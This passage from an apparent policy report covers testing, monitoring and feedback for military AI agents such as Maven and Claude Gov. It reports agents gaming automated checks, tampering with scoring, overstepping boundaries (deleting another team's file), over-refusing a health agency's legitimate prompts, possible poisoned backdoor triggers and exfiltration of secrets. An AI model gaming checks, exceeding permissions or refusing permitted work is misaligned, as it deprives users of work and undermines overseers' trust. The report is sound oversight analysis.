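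Sampling can start only once people are using the system, so it is more useful during a limited first deployment than for deciding whether to deploy at all. The reviewers need clearances and time, and the government has to keep the records because the model's developer usually cannot see them. The situations that matter most, such as an agent having both a reason and an opportunity to exceed its permissions, are also rare in ordinary work. Testers still have to build scenarios for these situations. The best they can do is to use real documents and tools, and to treat good behaviour in the scenarios as weaker evidence than bad behaviour.

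## Testing a model that keeps changing

Operational testers need a production-representative test article, one close enough to what units will receive that the differences would not affect the result. Missile testers can usually get one by waiting until the factory is ready, since the thousandth missile should closely resemble the tenth. A deployed language system can change in at least seven ways, and its version number reflects only some of them.

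| What changes | Who or what changes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Vendor | A new release replaces the old model |
| Instructions | Integrator | Standing text now asks for shorter summaries |
| Tools | Integrator or program office | An agent gains access to a supply database |
| Retrieved data | Everyone who files a report | The search tool finds yesterday's intelligence |
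| Memory | The agent itself | Notes from last week's work affect today's |
| Safeguards | Vendor or integrator | A filter starts blocking questions about targets |
| Users' habits | Analysts | After three months, people stop opening the sources |

Some of these changes, such as new intelligence reports, don't invalidate a test. Testers can include a wide range of documents in a trial, just as they fire missiles at a range of temperatures, and the result then applies to similar documents. But they can't test a model that the vendor hasn't trained yet, and it is hard to imitate the notes that an agent will have collected after six months of work.

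### What test methods take for granted

Richard and colleagues examined 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly by American, British and NATO defence bodies, to identify what each practice assumes about the system under test. They included a practice only if the document made clear what it examined, at what stage and against which criterion. They identified eight assumptions, grouped into four clusters, and argue that agents weaken all eight.

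Three of the assumptions are that, in advance, testers can sort the system's behaviour into classes and sample each class, know what inputs it will receive, and know which other systems it will connect to. But an agent makes up its own sequence of actions, chooses what to read, and may gain new tools after approval. In one example, an agent proposes to move a maintenance unit between support areas and to reassign the force protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Testers who sort actions by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might test only the harmless one.

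Another three concern stability: that repeated trials are comparable, that old evidence still applies, and that the system's objective stays fixed.

The seventh assumption is that a component will behave in the assembled system much as it did alone. In a team of agents, one agent's free text becomes another's input, so nobody can fully specify the connection beforehand. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker succeeded 43% of the time by combining two models that each complied with fewer than 3% of unsafe requests when attacked alone. No military integrator would combine models for that purpose, but the result shows that good test results for each component don't guarantee that the system will perform well.

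The last assumption is that a human operator understands the system and has the time and authority to stop it. Approval rates measure this poorly because they rise both when an agent's proposals improve and when officers stop reading them.

The argument covers agents, so it applies to Agent Network, which the department launched in June with a promise of "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". It does not cover models that answer one question and keep no memory, so much of it does not apply to a simple document summariser.

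### One agent, several watches

One of the paper's scenarios helps distinguish the three kinds of stability. In it, an agent maintains the map of ships, aircraft and submarines around a naval task group. It combines radar, sonar and allied reports, decides which sensors to query when it finds a gap, and carries the map from one watch to the next so the relieving officer doesn't have to start again.

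**Repeatability.** If testers run an agent through the same afternoon scenario twenty times, it may query a patrol aircraft first in one run and start with sonar in another. The first answer affects the next query, so small differences grow. If each step had an independent 1% chance of error, a 50-step run would contain at least one error about 39% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Real errors are not independent, since an agent may recover from one or build on it, but a low error rate per step is still weak evidence that the agent will complete a long task reliably.

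Memory makes tests even harder to repeat. If testers wipe the agent's memory before each run, the runs are comparable, but the results apply only to a newly installed agent. Leaving the memory alone makes each run depend on the ones before it. A reasonable compromise is to save the memory after one day, one month and three months of realistic work, then run a batch of trials from each saved copy.

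**Evidence currency** is the assumption that a test result remains valid until someone formally changes the system. Suppose an agent tracking ships sees a slow contact, infers that it is a fishing boat and stores the label. Two watches later, an officer sees "fishing boat" on the map with nothing to show that it was a guess. The label also affects the agent's later queries, because the agent does not check a contact it has labeled a fishing boat. Nobody has changed the software, so no rule requires another test, although the agent no longer behaves as it did in the trial. Freezing its memory would preserve the tested configuration but remove the continuity between watches that made the agent useful.

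Recent experiments suggest that experience alone can substantially change an agent's conduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could cheat by getting work past an automated check without doing the task properly. Of the agents that had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Labelling the cheat as rejected offered little protection, because most agents still copied it.

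A tester who started every trial with an empty record would have found the lower rate and missed what happened after exposure. But Vaid deliberately showed agents a cheat, and a naval map has no automated check for an agent to exploit. The experiments show that the effect can be large, but not how large it would be in a military system.

**Objective stability.** If the watch officer tells the agent to prioritize submarines and it shifts its attention to surface ships overnight, new intelligence may have justified the shift, or the agent may have misread the order. The map would look the same either way. Richard and colleagues found several proposed measures of such drift but no standard one. Testers could build pairs of cases with known right answers, where one case adds information that justifies a change of priority and the other adds an irrelevant distraction.

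The case for frequent retesting is stronger for models than for human officers, who also vary, misremember things and reinterpret orders but aren't retested every month. Armed forces have long experience of how officers fail, and they give them responsibility gradually. A faulty update can also reach every ship that uses the same agent in the same week, while one officer's bad habit stays mostly on one ship.

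### Narrower claims

An assurance case consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. Richard and colleagues think that agents mainly damage the argument, because even though the tests may be sound and the claim clear, an agent's behaviour in tests no longer shows how it will behave in service. They conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim about how an agent system behaves, and set out ten narrower claims that testers might support if the methods mature.

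One possible claim is that the agent is fit for a particular role under stated conditions. The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose makers declare the roads, speeds and weather that a car can handle and then test it on a sample of those conditions. This will be harder to apply in war because an enemy will try to create conditions outside the declared range.

Testers also need to recognise a bad sequence of actions even when the final answer looks right. This requires them to grade every step, which is slow for people. Language models can grade faster, but their verdicts can change when a rubric is reworded without altering its meaning. Richard and colleagues also cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised graders' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues recommend using language models as graders for exploring and sorting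 results, but not for certification.

Rules that a program enforces before an agent acts are more dependable. A checker could block any order to move a unit unless an officer had approved it. Such rules work for actions that people can define precisely, so they can't ensure that an agent does what the commander intended.

To test stability, testers would first measure how much the agent varies from run to run, so they can tell real change from ordinary variation. They would then need to trace a change to its cause and correct it everywhere. In the naval example, if the agent has already copied the label "fishing boat" into a summary and sent it to another ship, they would have to correct those copies too.

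These conclusions rest on public documents and about a dozen interviews with people the researchers found through personal connections. The researchers ran no experiments, so they inferred the weaknesses from how agents work and what the test methods require. Classified programs may already have solved some of the problems. Many of the proposed remedies are new, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The paper is therefore a good guide to what testers should check, but not to how often agents fail.

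### A report on a retired model

Frequent updates make a system hard to test even if it has no memory. Suppose a vendor releases a new model every month, and the department puts each one into service within 30 days, the target in its January strategy. Testers begin a 60-day operational test on the day version 1 enters service, then take 30 days to write their report.

If every release takes equally long to reach users, version 2 arrives on day 30, version 3 on day 60 and version 4 on day 90, when the report appears. The report describes a model that left service 60 days earlier, halfway through its test. If deployment takes the full 30 days, the vendor has also just released version 5.

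Monthly releases are an assumption, but new models do come out often. The security company Gray Swan publishes a record of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists reports on five models from Google and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November. These were different models rather than successive versions of one.

The department could keep each version longer. If a version stays in service for *I* days, and testing and reporting together take *D* days, a finished report covers the version in use for 1 − *D*/*I* of the time. If *D* is 90 days, that fraction is zero for a version kept 90 days, half for one kept 180 days and about three quarters for one kept a year. But by the end of that year, analysts would be using a model twelve releases behind. DOT&E argued in its fiscal 2024 report that the advantage in future conflicts would go to whichever side could fix and improve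 its software fastest and most reliably.

Starting the test on the day of public release would save up to 30 days, but the integrator would have to give testers a working system that day, with its tools and secret documents connected. Building that system presumably takes up much of the 30 days. A shorter test would also save time, but it would provide less evidence about rare failures.

The late report is still useful for the parts of the system that stayed the same. If analysts couldn't open the source documents on a slow network, they probably still can't, and the program office can fix that without knowing anything about version 4.

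### What survives a change of vendor

Maven's move from Claude to other companies' models raises the same problem on a larger scale. Evidence about the job remains most useful because it doesn't depend on whose model is in use. Examples are a set of old questions with agreed answers, a measurement of how long analysts take without AI, and a record of the workload on a bad night. Evidence about Palantir's own software, such as its search tool and map display, should mostly remain useful too, although instructions that engineers tuned for Claude may work poorly with ChatGPT.

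After a switch to a new model, testers would need to measure again how often analysts catch errors. That rate depends on both the analysts and the kind of error, since a fluent mistake with a plausible source is harder to notice than an odd one. From the day of the switch, testers should stop relying on evidence about the old model's accuracy and behavior.

Gray Swan's results show how much agents' behavior can differ from one model to another. The company gave agents built on 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which they cheated. Cheating included tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was still using.

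GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The gap between Astra and Fable may be partly chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8%. Chance can't plausibly explain Grok's much higher rate.

These figures are for the public models, not the military versions, which may have different instructions, safeguards and tools. Grok inside Maven could behave much better, or worse. But the figures do show that Claude's good conduct is no evidence that its replacement will behave well. Emil Michael cited user preferences and speed to Vincent, but neither shows whether an agent stays within its permissions.

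Models from the same vendor also differ, so staying with one vendor doesn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. Rankings also depend on the measure. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material they read, which might matter more to an intelligence analyst than cheating does.

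Safeguards against deliberate misuse also vary widely between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the safety research group FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by more than a hundredfold under identical conditions.

Michael wants to use several vendors' models, and Richard and colleagues give a safety reason for doing so, since systems built on the same one or two models can all fail together. But each added model needs its own tests of accuracy and conduct, and updates to three models will arrive about three times as often as updates to one.

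### Keeping the evidence current

The least demanding remedy is a regression suite, a fixed set of tasks that testers run on every new version to see whether anything has become worse. It can run overnight without any analysts, so it can't show how people will use the new version.

Small test suites also produce ambiguous results. Suppose the old model gets 92 of 100 questions right and the new one gets 88. The standard error of the difference is about 4.2 percentage points, so the new model could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points better to 12 points worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 92% to 88%, testers would need roughly 880 questions for each model. They would need fewer if they gave both models the same questions and the two tended to miss the same ones.

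A re-testing trigger is an event that calls for more testing than the suite provides. The usual trigger is a declared change, such as new weights or a new tool, and the new tests should cover whatever the change could affect. For example, a new supply database calls for trials of supply tasks, and a new vendor calls for another trial with analysts. Triggers based on declared changes would miss the fishing boat case, so Richard and colleagues also suggest triggers based on behaviour, modelled on practice in aviation and nuclear power.

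The program office could keep a frozen copy of the system as testers approved it, including its starting memory. Every week, staff would give the copy a sample of the real inputs and compare its actions with those of the system in service. The copy has to stay fixed because a baseline that keeps adjusting to recent behaviour can hide a slow decline. If the weights, tools and instructions are the same, a growing gap probably comes from accumulated memory. Nobody yet knows how large a gap should lead to a new test, and the comparison uses computing power that is scarce on a classified network.

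If a test result has an expiry date, the approval based on it lapses unless a named official renews it, rather than continuing until somebody objects. Suppose, for illustration, that each month brings a 10% chance of an important change that nobody notices. The chance that the evidence still applies is then 81% after two months and 53% after six, so an official who wanted it to stay above 80% would set the expiry at two months. A real program would have to estimate the monthly chance from experience. Expiry dates achieve little if officials renew approvals without looking at new evidence, so it makes sense to specify in advance what evidence a renewal requires.

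With staged fielding, a small group uses the new version while everyone else keeps the old one. If 50 analysts try the new version for two weeks on their normal work, the program office can compare them directly with colleagues still using the old one. The comparison may show that the new model is slower, or that people have stopped checking its output. A two-week trial fits within a 30-day deadline, but 50 people are unlikely to encounter a rare failure.

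Of these remedies, only monitoring in service can detect a change in users' habits months after everyone has the new version. According to Richard and colleagues, current monitoring detects unusual data better than unusual behaviour by an agent. Tracing a bad decision to a particular memory also requires the system to record each memory's source when storing it, and few systems do.

A large regression suite and a short staged release may be enough for most updates to a summariser with no memory. An agent with memory can change between updates, so it also needs behavioural triggers and an expiry date.

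### What the existing rules offer

The Pentagon's two test offices both accept that the systems they test will keep changing. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, an undated web page by the developmental test office, DTE&A, calls fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past". The office wants testing to continue after fielding, but says formally approved policy is not yet available and refers testers to guidebooks.

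DOT&E has gone further, at least in its written policy. In December 2024 its director signed a new policy for operational testing and the department's first manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. DOT&E acknowledged that dedicated operational tests alone can't adequately cover complex software and AI, and said it was developing methods for systems that change continuously. Its introduction to the fiscal 2024 report does not specify how large an update must be to require a new test.

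Under guidance the US Food and Drug Administration issued in August 2024, a manufacturer can describe in advance which changes it expects to make to a medical device and how it will check them. Richard and colleagues suggest similar plans for military agents. A program office might get advance approval for monthly model updates from the same vendor, as long as each passed a regression suite and a staged release. A new vendor or a new power to act would not be covered. Such plans would suit small, predictable updates but would work less well for frontier models, since a new release may behave in ways that even its developer didn't expect.

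DOT&E also wrote that the department must deliberately test its ability to reprogram systems quickly. The same reasoning applies to language model updates. Testers could give a program office a new version with a known fault, such as a tendency to drop dissenting reports from summaries, and see whether the office finds the fault before the version reaches every analyst. They could also time how long the office takes to restore the old version. The results would stay useful longer than a score for any one model, because the same office will probably handle the next update similarly.

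## What developers cannot see in classified use

Once a test ends and the test team leaves, developers can fix only the faults they find out about. To recognise a fault, they often need to know how people are using the system. In 1991 the Army office responsible for the Patriot air-defence missile was wrong about how long crews kept it switched on. On 25 February a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans.

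### The Patriot's clock

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time. The Army originally designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, and expected crews to run it for only a few hours before moving. When the radar spotted a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next, then searched only the range gate, a small area around that point.

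The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count into a number with a fractional part. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer had only 24 bits to store the result. The error was less than a ten-millionth of a second per count, but it accumulated. The range gate was off by about 7 metres after one hour, 55 metres after eight hours and 687 metres after 100 hours.

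American commanders had portable data recorders but left them off because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used theirs, and on 11 February the Patriot office received Israeli data in which the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. A Patriot can't track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. The shift grew in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50% after about 20 hours. Army officials did not use the data to work out this 20-hour limit. They thought the Israelis were unusual in running a battery for eight hours at a stretch.

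They still released corrected software within five days. On 21 February they also warned crews that "very long run times" could throw off the targeting, but they did not say how long that was. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud came. The corrected software did not arrive until the next day because the Army had needed time to arrange wartime transport.

Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The crew needed to know about the 20-hour limit, and the Patriot office needed to be told how long crews ran their Patriot batteries without a restart. Tests on freshly started batteries would have missed the fault no matter how many missiles they engaged. The Army ran an endurance test after the war.

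### How a lab learns from ordinary use

A company that offers a language model to the public has much better information than the Patriot office had, because it can log prompts, replies, tool calls and errors, within the limits of its privacy terms and business contracts. In those logs, the company can find uses that nobody planned for, such as people pasting 300-page documents into a tool that engineers tested on ten pages.

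Users can also rate answers, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A rating shows whether the user liked an answer, which is a poor guide to accuracy if the user can't check it. Programmers give more useful feedback without meaning to. If the model's code fails, they often paste the error message into the same conversation, so the log contains both the answer and evidence that it was wrong.

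The commercial version of Claude has automated safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit over its blacklisting.

Customers also report incidents. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial Claude, which refused some of its staff's prompts. Once Anthropic learned of the refusals, it worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. The government later cited the episode against Anthropic in court, but the judge found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency was unhappy with the fix. The episode is a good example of ordinary feedback because the fault depended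 on who the customer was. Refusing a prompt from an anonymous member of the public can make sense when refusing the same prompt from a disease specialist would be a mistake.

### What a classified network removes

Anthropic supplied the Defense Department with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and could not alter a model or shut it down once the department had installed it. The company told an appeals court the same thing, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had a legal interest in showing that it had no access, but the government, which had an interest in proving the opposite, backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door.

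Without logs, a developer can't see when people use a model in unexpected ways, which can make its results worse even if the model stays the same. For example, a model that summarises ten reports well may do badly when analysts start giving it 200. In his memorandum justifying the blacklisting, Emil Michael warned that Claude could "drift", and the court answered that deployed models are static and cannot degrade by themselves. That is true of the weights, but the Patriot's calculation did not change between the first hour and the hundredth either, and its error still grew.

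Users' ratings of the models also stay inside the network unless an official shares them, as Michael did when he told Vincent and other reporters which models Maven's users liked. Anthropic told the court that it had "only ever received positive feedback" about Claude's performance from government customers. Claude may have worked well, but complaints may also have stopped with a security officer or an integrator, because the department accessed Claude Gov through other companies' platforms.

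Misuse monitoring was weaker in Claude Gov than in the commercial product. A safeguard recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans was therefore only a contract term, which the company could not enforce by technical means. Nor could it directly see whether the department was complying.

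Incident reports are the most sensitive kind of feedback, since a useful one describes what a secret system did wrong during a secret task. Even asking for one can be risky. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, and he cited this in arguing that the company was a supply-chain risk. The district court could not tell from the record whether the executive's concern was about Claude's ability, the law, morality or something else. Before the blacklisting, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. An official may reasonably worry about a supplier that wants a say in operations, but a lab can't learn whether its model worked without asking how it was used, and other vendors may now be reluctant to ask.

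Public test reports could have filled a small part of the gap, but the department has taken DOT&E's off the web.

### Content, context and outcome

A security clearance solves only part of this problem. Suppose an analyst asks a model whether activity at a foreign port means a fleet is about to sail. The content is the question, the documents the model retrieved, and its answer. The context includes how much time the analyst had, whether the analyst opened the sources, and what the assessment was for. The outcome is whether the fleet sailed.

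A cleared engineer beside the analyst can see the content and much of the context. But the outcome may come three weeks later, after the engineer has left, and the evidence may belong to a special access program that the engineer can't enter. Some questions never get a clear answer. A sound assessment can also turn out wrong through bad luck, so the engineer would need to see many outcomes to judge the model. At Dhahran, by contrast, the outcome was obvious to everyone, but the Patriot office had lacked a piece of context.

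A developer may also hear about very few failures because most never reach a security reviewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 200 serious errors a year on a secret network. Analysts notice one in five, or 40, and report a quarter of those, or ten. If reviewers release one report in five, the developer hears about two errors. Even if they released every report, the developer would hear about ten. Those ten would also be a biased sample, because analysts are more likely to notice an absurd error than a plausible one that cites a real source.

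Better release procedures are therefore worth having, but they can't replace random checks of the model's ordinary work, including answers that nobody complained about.

### What the government cannot see

The government also cannot see everything about the models it uses. A vendor may let customers run a model without letting them inspect its weights, its training data or the results of internal tests. Michael's memorandum described Claude as a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government later conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model of its kind.

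Government testers can still study what the model does. Before each new Claude model went into service, the department and cloud providers ran security tests and their own evaluations. Evaluators gave the model prompts that imitated real work and compared its behaviour with that of other models and people. Anthropic did not run or supervise these evaluations. The court noted that the record contained no explanation of why such testing would miss drift or hidden biases.

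A fault may appear only in response to a rare input. In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, a memorandum from the safety research group Apollo Research, Pistillo and Stix (2025) warn that someone could poison a model so that a trigger in the input causes behaviour its developers did not intend. A few thousand ordinary prompts might never include that trigger. This is a reason for testers to seek more access to every vendor's model, and it doesn't count against Anthropic in particular.

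Testers would probably gain more from a lab's list of known weaknesses. In January, Amodei told Michael by email that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". If a lab tells government testers, for instance, that its model tends to miss corrections near the end of long documents, they can focus their trials on that weakness instead of finding it by chance.

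Sometimes neither the developer nor the department has test evidence for a use. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began the lawsuit, states that Anthropic had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. With no lab results to use, the department would have had to produce the evidence itself, and only it has the weapons, data and operators to do so.

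Custom models can make the problem worse for both sides. Pistillo and Stix describe 2025 agreements under which labs would build versions of their models for classified work, including by training them further on the department's data. A lab's experience with its public model may not apply to these versions. If the extra data are secret, the model could reproduce parts of them, so it would presumably have to stay inside the classified network, where most of the lab's own experts could not run it.

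DOT&E can ask for records that a lab can't see, but its secure workspace for reading them has shrunk.

### What the vendors have disclosed

On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives their purpose as "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth that the department had given Congress almost no detail about the contracts. She asked for their full text and for an explanation of how the department compares the accuracy of different vendors' models.

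Reflection, one of the eight companies, had not yet released a model to the public, according to Warren. The department could study civilians' experience with ChatGPT or Gemini, but it had no such record for Reflection.

OpenAI has published the most detail. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment with safety software that the company runs and updates. The software includes classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs or outputs for forbidden uses such as mass domestic surveillance. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says these arrangements let it independently verify that the department is respecting the company's limits.

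That can be true only if someone at OpenAI receives some information about use. The statement does not specify whether staff can read prompts and replies or see only the classifiers' results, how long anyone keeps the records, or whether staff can share lessons with colleagues who lack clearances. A researcher "in the loop" might review conversations every day or attend a monthly meeting. A classifier that recognises surveillance of Americans will also not detect errors in a summary of a naval report.

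OpenAI wrote this in February and March, before Maven's move to ChatGPT became public, so it doesn't show whether the same arrangements apply inside Palantir's software. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". OpenAI said that other labs had weakened their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. That description fits the court's account of Claude Gov fairly well. But the two companies are competitors, and outsiders can't check either one's view of OpenAI's system without seeing it operate.

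Anthropic has disclosed more about what it could not see in classified use than about what it learned. It said in its complaint that it built Claude Gov on "direct feedback" from national security agencies, which wanted better handling of classified information, stronger skills in important languages and more sophisticated analysis of cybersecurity data. It also made the models less likely to refuse military tasks. Some information therefore did leave the agencies, at least as general requirements. Some Anthropic staff have security clearances, but the company does not say in the complaint whether they saw actual failures, or whether agencies told them how often the models were wrong.

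Google's public statements are much less specific. According to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), a spokesperson said that the company's amended contract gives the Pentagon API access, which lets the department's software send requests directly to Google's models. Google also said that it supports both classified and unclassified projects, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Neither statement specifies who can read or store classified prompts.

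Other accounts suggest that Google has less control than OpenAI claims to have. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), relying on The Information, reported that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal, wrote that Google "affirms it can't veto usage", according to Fortune (2026). Google employees trying to stop the deal had argued in a letter to the chief executive that harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge" on networks cut off from the internet, The Next Web reported. They wrote the letter before Google signed the deal, so it is not evidence of what the final contract allows.

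Most of what the public knows about xAI's terms comes from reporters. Fortune wrote that xAI had agreed to terms similar to Google's, but that doesn't establish whether xAI has cleared staff on site, what it logs, or whether the Grok in Maven has the same safeguards as the public version. This gap is important because the public Grok 4.7 cheated in half of Gray Swan's test runs.

### The school in Minab

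On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The article summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. The officials said investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike.

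Erfan's headline goes further than this. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of the same Bloomberg report, also overstates the AI's role in its headline, which calls Palantir's AI the origin of the strike. Its text lists excessive use of Maven as one of several contributing factors. Over-reliance also describes how people used a system. Staff could have relied too heavily on software that processed old images correctly, or on software that made its own errors.

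The findings of the Pentagon's investigation into the Iran school strike were still secret in late November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon began the investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays reporting by CNN. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

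Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was to blame, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven was reportedly still running Claude at the time, as Trump had ordered the phase-out only the day before. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

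Amodei's answer is consistent with the court's finding that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts. It is equally consistent with Claude having summarised a document about the site, done unrelated work elsewhere in Maven, or had no part in the strike. To find out which happened, an investigator would need to know whether Maven called the model while staff were preparing this target, which documents the model received, and whether their dates were visible. The investigator would also need to know what the officers saw on their screens and how long they had to check it.

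In the port example, the analyst's engineer could see the content but might never learn the outcome. The outcome at Minab is public, but the developer lacks the content and the context. Anthropic therefore can't check its newer models for any error Claude made, or use its own records to show that Claude made none. OpenAI and xAI, whose models took over Claude's work in Maven, have as much reason as Anthropic to want to know what happened, because any fault in how officers used the system could have persisted after the change of model.

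### Ways to get the lessons out

Letting vendors connect to the network and read everything would expose the Pentagon's secrets to several companies at once. Pistillo and Stix add that a model might itself send secret information to company staff without clearances. People inside the network should therefore control what leaves it. The table compares five ways they could pass on what they learn, based on how much each can convey to someone who could act on it.

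| Channel | Content | Context | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-held logs | Full | Partial | Only if analysts add it later |
| Sanitised failure reports | In outline | A little | If known |
| Synthetic reproductions | An imitation | Very little | A known right answer |
| Cleared liaison teams | Full | Most | Sometimes |
| Incident registry | A category | A category | If known |

**Government-held logs** stay on the classified network, where cleared testers and investigators can search them. They should record the conversation, the model version, the documents it retrieved and the tools it used. A spy who stole them would learn what American analysts were trying to find out. Keeping each program's logs separate limits the damage from a theft, but it also makes it harder to notice that several programs have the same fault. The developer learns from the logs only if somebody reads them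 and passes on the lesson. Logging also needs to be on by default, since the Americans' Patriot recorders recorded nothing while they were switched off.

A sanitised failure report describes the problem without the secrets. An official might write that the model ignored a correction when the correction was much shorter than the original report. A lab could act on that without knowing which country the reports were about. Each failure report takes a reviewer's time, and a long series could reveal what an agency is working on even if no single report does. The reviewer may also remove the detail that caused the failure. Warnings sent to users can have the same weakness. The Army accurately warned Patriot crews about "very long run times" but left out the number they needed.

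**A synthetic reproduction** replaces the secret documents with invented ones that make the model fail in the same way. Cleared staff would invent a port and its ships but keep the length, order and contradictions of the originals. They would then run the model several times on each version. If it fails on 6 of 20 runs with the real documents and 5 of 20 with the invented ones, the invented documents have probably preserved the cause. If it never fails on the invented ones, the staff have probably removed something that contributes to the failure.

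The lab can run a good reproduction as often as it likes and add it to a regression suite. The staff should keep a few variants to themselves, in case the lab trains its model to pass the examples without fixing the underlying fault. An invented port may resemble the real one too closely, which is a security risk. The method also can't easily reproduce failures that depend on memory an agent has built up over months or on an analyst's tiredness, and it takes skilled people away from other work.

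**A cleared liaison team** sends the vendor's engineers to the users. There is a precedent in Maven, whose team put engineers alongside military users to study how they worked, as Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record*. They learned that good image recognition was of little use to an analyst working across eight disconnected screens. The team would probably not have learned this from logs of a model's answers.

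Each engineer a developer sends to a classified site is one more person who knows secrets and may later take that knowledge to a competitor. Clearances are also slow. Anthropic's permission to handle top secret work took 18 months, longer than most models stay current. Engineers on site can't tell uncleared colleagues what they saw, so they may understand a fault but be unable to describe it to the person who could fix it. They are useful for repairing the system but are poor judges of whether it works, because their employer wants the deployment to continue.

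An incident registry collects short entries from every agency and vendor in a common format, recording details such as the model version, the kind of task, what went wrong and whether anyone caught it in time. Pooling these reports makes rare faults easier to recognize. An analyst who asks 20 questions a day would see a fault that affects one answer in 10,000 about once every two working years, and would probably dismiss it as a fluke. A thousand such analysts would together see it about twice a day.

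Public registries can't track incidents in classified use, because they depend on public information. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on news articles. Its entry *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026) lists the negotiations as "Complementary Information", since the press had reported no actual harm. A classified registry could include more, but an adversary who stole it would have a list of the models' weaknesses. The full version would have to stay secret, with a less detailed extract for vendors.

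A registry also needs data on how much people use each model. Forty incidents with one model and ten with another do not show that the first is less reliable if analysts asked it ten times as many questions. The department already publishes usage figures for its whole workforce, reporting that more than 1.3 million staff had written "tens of millions of prompts" in five months. Warren criticised this as evidence only of quantity. Similar counts for each classified system, combined with failures from the registry and a random check of ordinary work, would give a rough failure rate.

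Logs are the most urgent of the five, because people can write reports and build reproductions months after a failure but can't recover a conversation that nobody saved. For a recurring fault, the best thing to send the lab is probably a synthetic reproduction, built with a liaison engineer's help. Pistillo and Stix want testers to send worrying behaviour found in operational tests back to developmental testing, and the same process could work for faults found in service. If testers learn that a model becomes unreliable beyond, for example, 50 documents, the program office should tell analysts that limit immediately, without waiting for the repair.

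## When a test result can stop a deployment

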